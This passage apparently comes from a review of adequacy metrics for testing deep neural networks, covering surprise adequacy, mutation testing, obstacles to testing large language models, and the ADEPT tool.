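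*Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models* (Kim and Yoo, 2021) covered three kinds of text task. In text classification, accuracy fell as surprise rose, for both film reviews and news topics. The entropy of the network's output probabilities also worked well. But on film-review phrases with five levels of sentiment, where the network was right only 45% of the time, both measures did worse than two methods that run the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off. Kim and Yoo suspect that the training traces of such an inaccurate network are a poor standard of what is normal.

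The second task was to label words as names of people, places, organisations and so on. Kim and Yoo treated each word as a separate classification, which gave traces of equal length. For some labels, the network was more accurate on the words that LSA rated more surprising, the reverse of what was expected. The traces of a single label often formed several clusters, and versions of LSA and MDSA that allow for this corrected some of the failures. Ordinary DSA also performed reliably well.

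Question answering was the hardest task. DSA does not apply, because the answers do not belong to classes. With the DocQA network, questions with high LSA could have more exact answers than those with low LSA. With BiDAF, MDSA made no difference, although it had been the best score for BiDAF in the 2020 study. The later study built its traces from the first and last words of the answer instead of averaging over the paragraph, and its copy of BiDAF was considerably more accurate. The earlier success may therefore have depended on how the traces were built or on a weaker network.

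### Networks with memory and agents that act

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state, or memory, from each step to the next. Kim and colleagues suggest recording its traces by unrolling it, treating each step as a separate layer, up to a fixed number of steps. Chauffeur has a recurrent part, but they computed its surprise from a convolutional layer, so the steering results don't test unrolling.

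DeepMutation++ has separate operators for recurrent networks, and an example shows why it is useful to mutate their memory. Suppose a network halves its hidden state at each step, adds the new input, and answers "yes" if the final state is above 1. The inputs 2, 0, 1 give states of 2, 1 and 1.5, so the answer is "yes". If a mutant's memory is erased before the last step, the final state is 1 and the answer becomes "no". The inputs 0, 0, 2 give "yes" either way. A test set therefore kills this mutant only if it includes a sequence for which the answer depends on earlier steps.

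In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent learns to choose actions that earn rewards, such as keeping a simulated car on a track. Each test is a starting situation rather than a single input. Once a mutant acts differently from the original, the two agents receive different inputs, so a tester can no longer compare their outputs one by one. The tester can instead compare their total rewards over many runs, using a statistical test like DeepCrime's. A mutant that acts differently may not be killed, because two routes may earn the same reward.

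For reinforcement learning agents, mutation operators could change the reward as well as the network. Rewarding speed without penalizing crashes, for example, would be a realistic mistake. The evaluations of DeepCrime and MuFF included no such agents, so their sensitivity figures can't be assumed to apply. Measuring surprise is also complicated because an agent's own actions generate its training data. Data from its early attempts may look nothing like data from later ones, and a tester would have to decide which counts as normal.

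### Obstacles in large language models

*Quality Assurance of A GPT-based Sentiment Analysis System* (2023) describes experiments with a GPT model fine-tuned on Amazon.com reviews, using surprise adequacy to detect anomalous data. Judging sentiment is still classification, with only a few possible outputs. For a model that writes essays or computer code, a tester faces several obstacles, and each one rules out different methods:

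| Obstacle | Methods it blocks | Methods that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the training data | LSA, DSA, MDSA, IDC, pre-training mutants, TEASMA | Post-training mutants, output probabilities |
| Too much training data to trace | LSA and DSA on the full data | Surprise on a sample; MDSA if one pass through the data is affordable |
| No output classes | DSA, class-based mutation score | LSA, MDSA, IDC; other mutation scores, given a way to grade answers |
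| Retraining too expensive | DeepCrime, probabilistic mutation testing | Post-training mutants |
| No agreed fault clusters | FDR, TEASMA | All the other scores, but with no check against faults |

Companies that publish a model's weights often keep its training text private. A tester can then alter the weights, but lacks the training data needed to record activation traces for measuring surprise or to train IDC's autoencoder. DANDI replaces missing training images with generated ones, but it works from a list of classes, which general text doesn't have. If the company offers the model only through a website, the tester also can't alter its weights or record its activations.

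Even with full access, the amount of data is a problem. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, each activation takes four bytes, and the training text contains a trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). Storing one trace per token would take about 16 petabytes. MDSA's covariance matrix would take only 67 megabytes, and a program could update it without storing the traces. But the program would still have to run all the text through the model, which was already the slowest step on ImageNet. Using a sample of the text is more practical, but if the sample leaves out a whole subject, questions on that subject will look surprising even though the model was trained on it.

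Open-ended answers make it harder to decide what counts as a mistake. A language model chooses each token from a fixed list, so a tester could treat tokens as classes and compute DSA, although a false statement may contain no unusual tokens and two correct answers may have few words in common. Mutation testing has the same difficulty. If the original model answers "Paris" and the mutant answers "It's Paris", their outputs differ but neither is wrong. Grading is straightforward for arithmetic or for code that comes with tests, but much harder for a summary.

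DeepCrime's repeated training is not feasible for a model that takes weeks to train once. A team that only fine-tunes an existing model could introduce faults into the fine-tuning data and repeat just that stage, but those mutants would not represent faults in the original training. MuFF's inhibitors take little computation to apply, but MuFF also needs a group of separately trained networks. A tester could instead shrink different weights in many copies of one model, but would not know how much the results depend on that particular training run.

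Testers can still calculate a score without fault clusters, but they lose the usual way to check how useful it is. The two Ottawa studies grouped errors by image features, true class and predicted class, and a bad summary has none of these. Grouping failures by similar wording might only sort them by topic. Three wrong answers about history, chemistry and football could share one cause, such as overlooking the word "not", and still end up in separate groups.

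Both Ottawa studies used image classifiers, and Kim and Yoo's text experiments used networks much older than today's language models. None of this work links surprise, input coverage or mutation scores to faults in a current large language model.

### What practitioners need and what ADEPT offers

*Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 developers from different fields about testing systems that keep changing. The difficulties identified include collecting test data, differences between offline tests and behaviour in use, and regression faults, where a new version fails on something the old one handled correctly. An earlier study, *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2022), drew on 87 survey responses and interviews with seven senior practitioners. Both samples are small for such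 a varied industry.

Test sets that kill many mutants might also be good at catching regressions, because an input that reveals a regression distinguishes the new version of a model from the old one, much as a killing input distinguishes a mutant from the original. Confirming this would require experiments on successive versions of real systems. Frequent updates also add work, because after each one a team has to generate new mutants and record the training traces again to measure surprise, though IDC requires neither step.

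Surprise adequacy is also used less in research than its citation count suggests. In a literature review, Kim and colleagues found that 15 of the 105 papers covered by an earlier review studied it directly, as did five of 52 later papers. The rest mentioned it only as background or related work.

According to Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, the developers in You's study also found adequacy metrics hard to choose and apply, because the tools work in different ways and some have no public code. ADEPT is a free program that runs many of the metrics from one command line:

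- neuron coverage and several of its refinements, including KMNC, NBC and SNAC
- LSA and DSA
- IDC
- mutation scores with post-training mutants in the style of DeepMutation++ and pre-training mutants in the style of DeepCrime
- deep boundary coverage, which measures how test inputs cover the boundaries between classes

ADEPT locates boundary points by bisection. It starts from two inputs that the network classifies differently and repeatedly halves the gap between them until it finds where the class changes.

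ADEPT takes a network, test data and, for some metrics, training data and a settings file. It checks that nothing is missing, does the preparation, and produces a report with the score, the settings and the time taken. It can save activation traces and mutants for later runs on the same network, so a team comparing five test sets needs to prepare them only once. This automation removes much tedious work, particularly for researchers comparing metrics under the same conditions.

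ADEPT has some limits. It leaves out MDSA, the surprise score that made the Hyundai study practical. It accepts only networks built with the Keras library, and Hyundai's was built with PyTorch. IDC works only if the user has already trained a variational autoencoder on suitable data. For mutation testing, ADEPT reports the plain share of mutants killed, a measure that Ma and colleagues rejected for large test sets.

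Kao and colleagues describe how the program works but report no experiment on whether its scores are related to faults. The program also doesn't supply target values, so a user whose test set gets 90% on neuron coverage and 40% on IDC still has to decide whether to collect more images.
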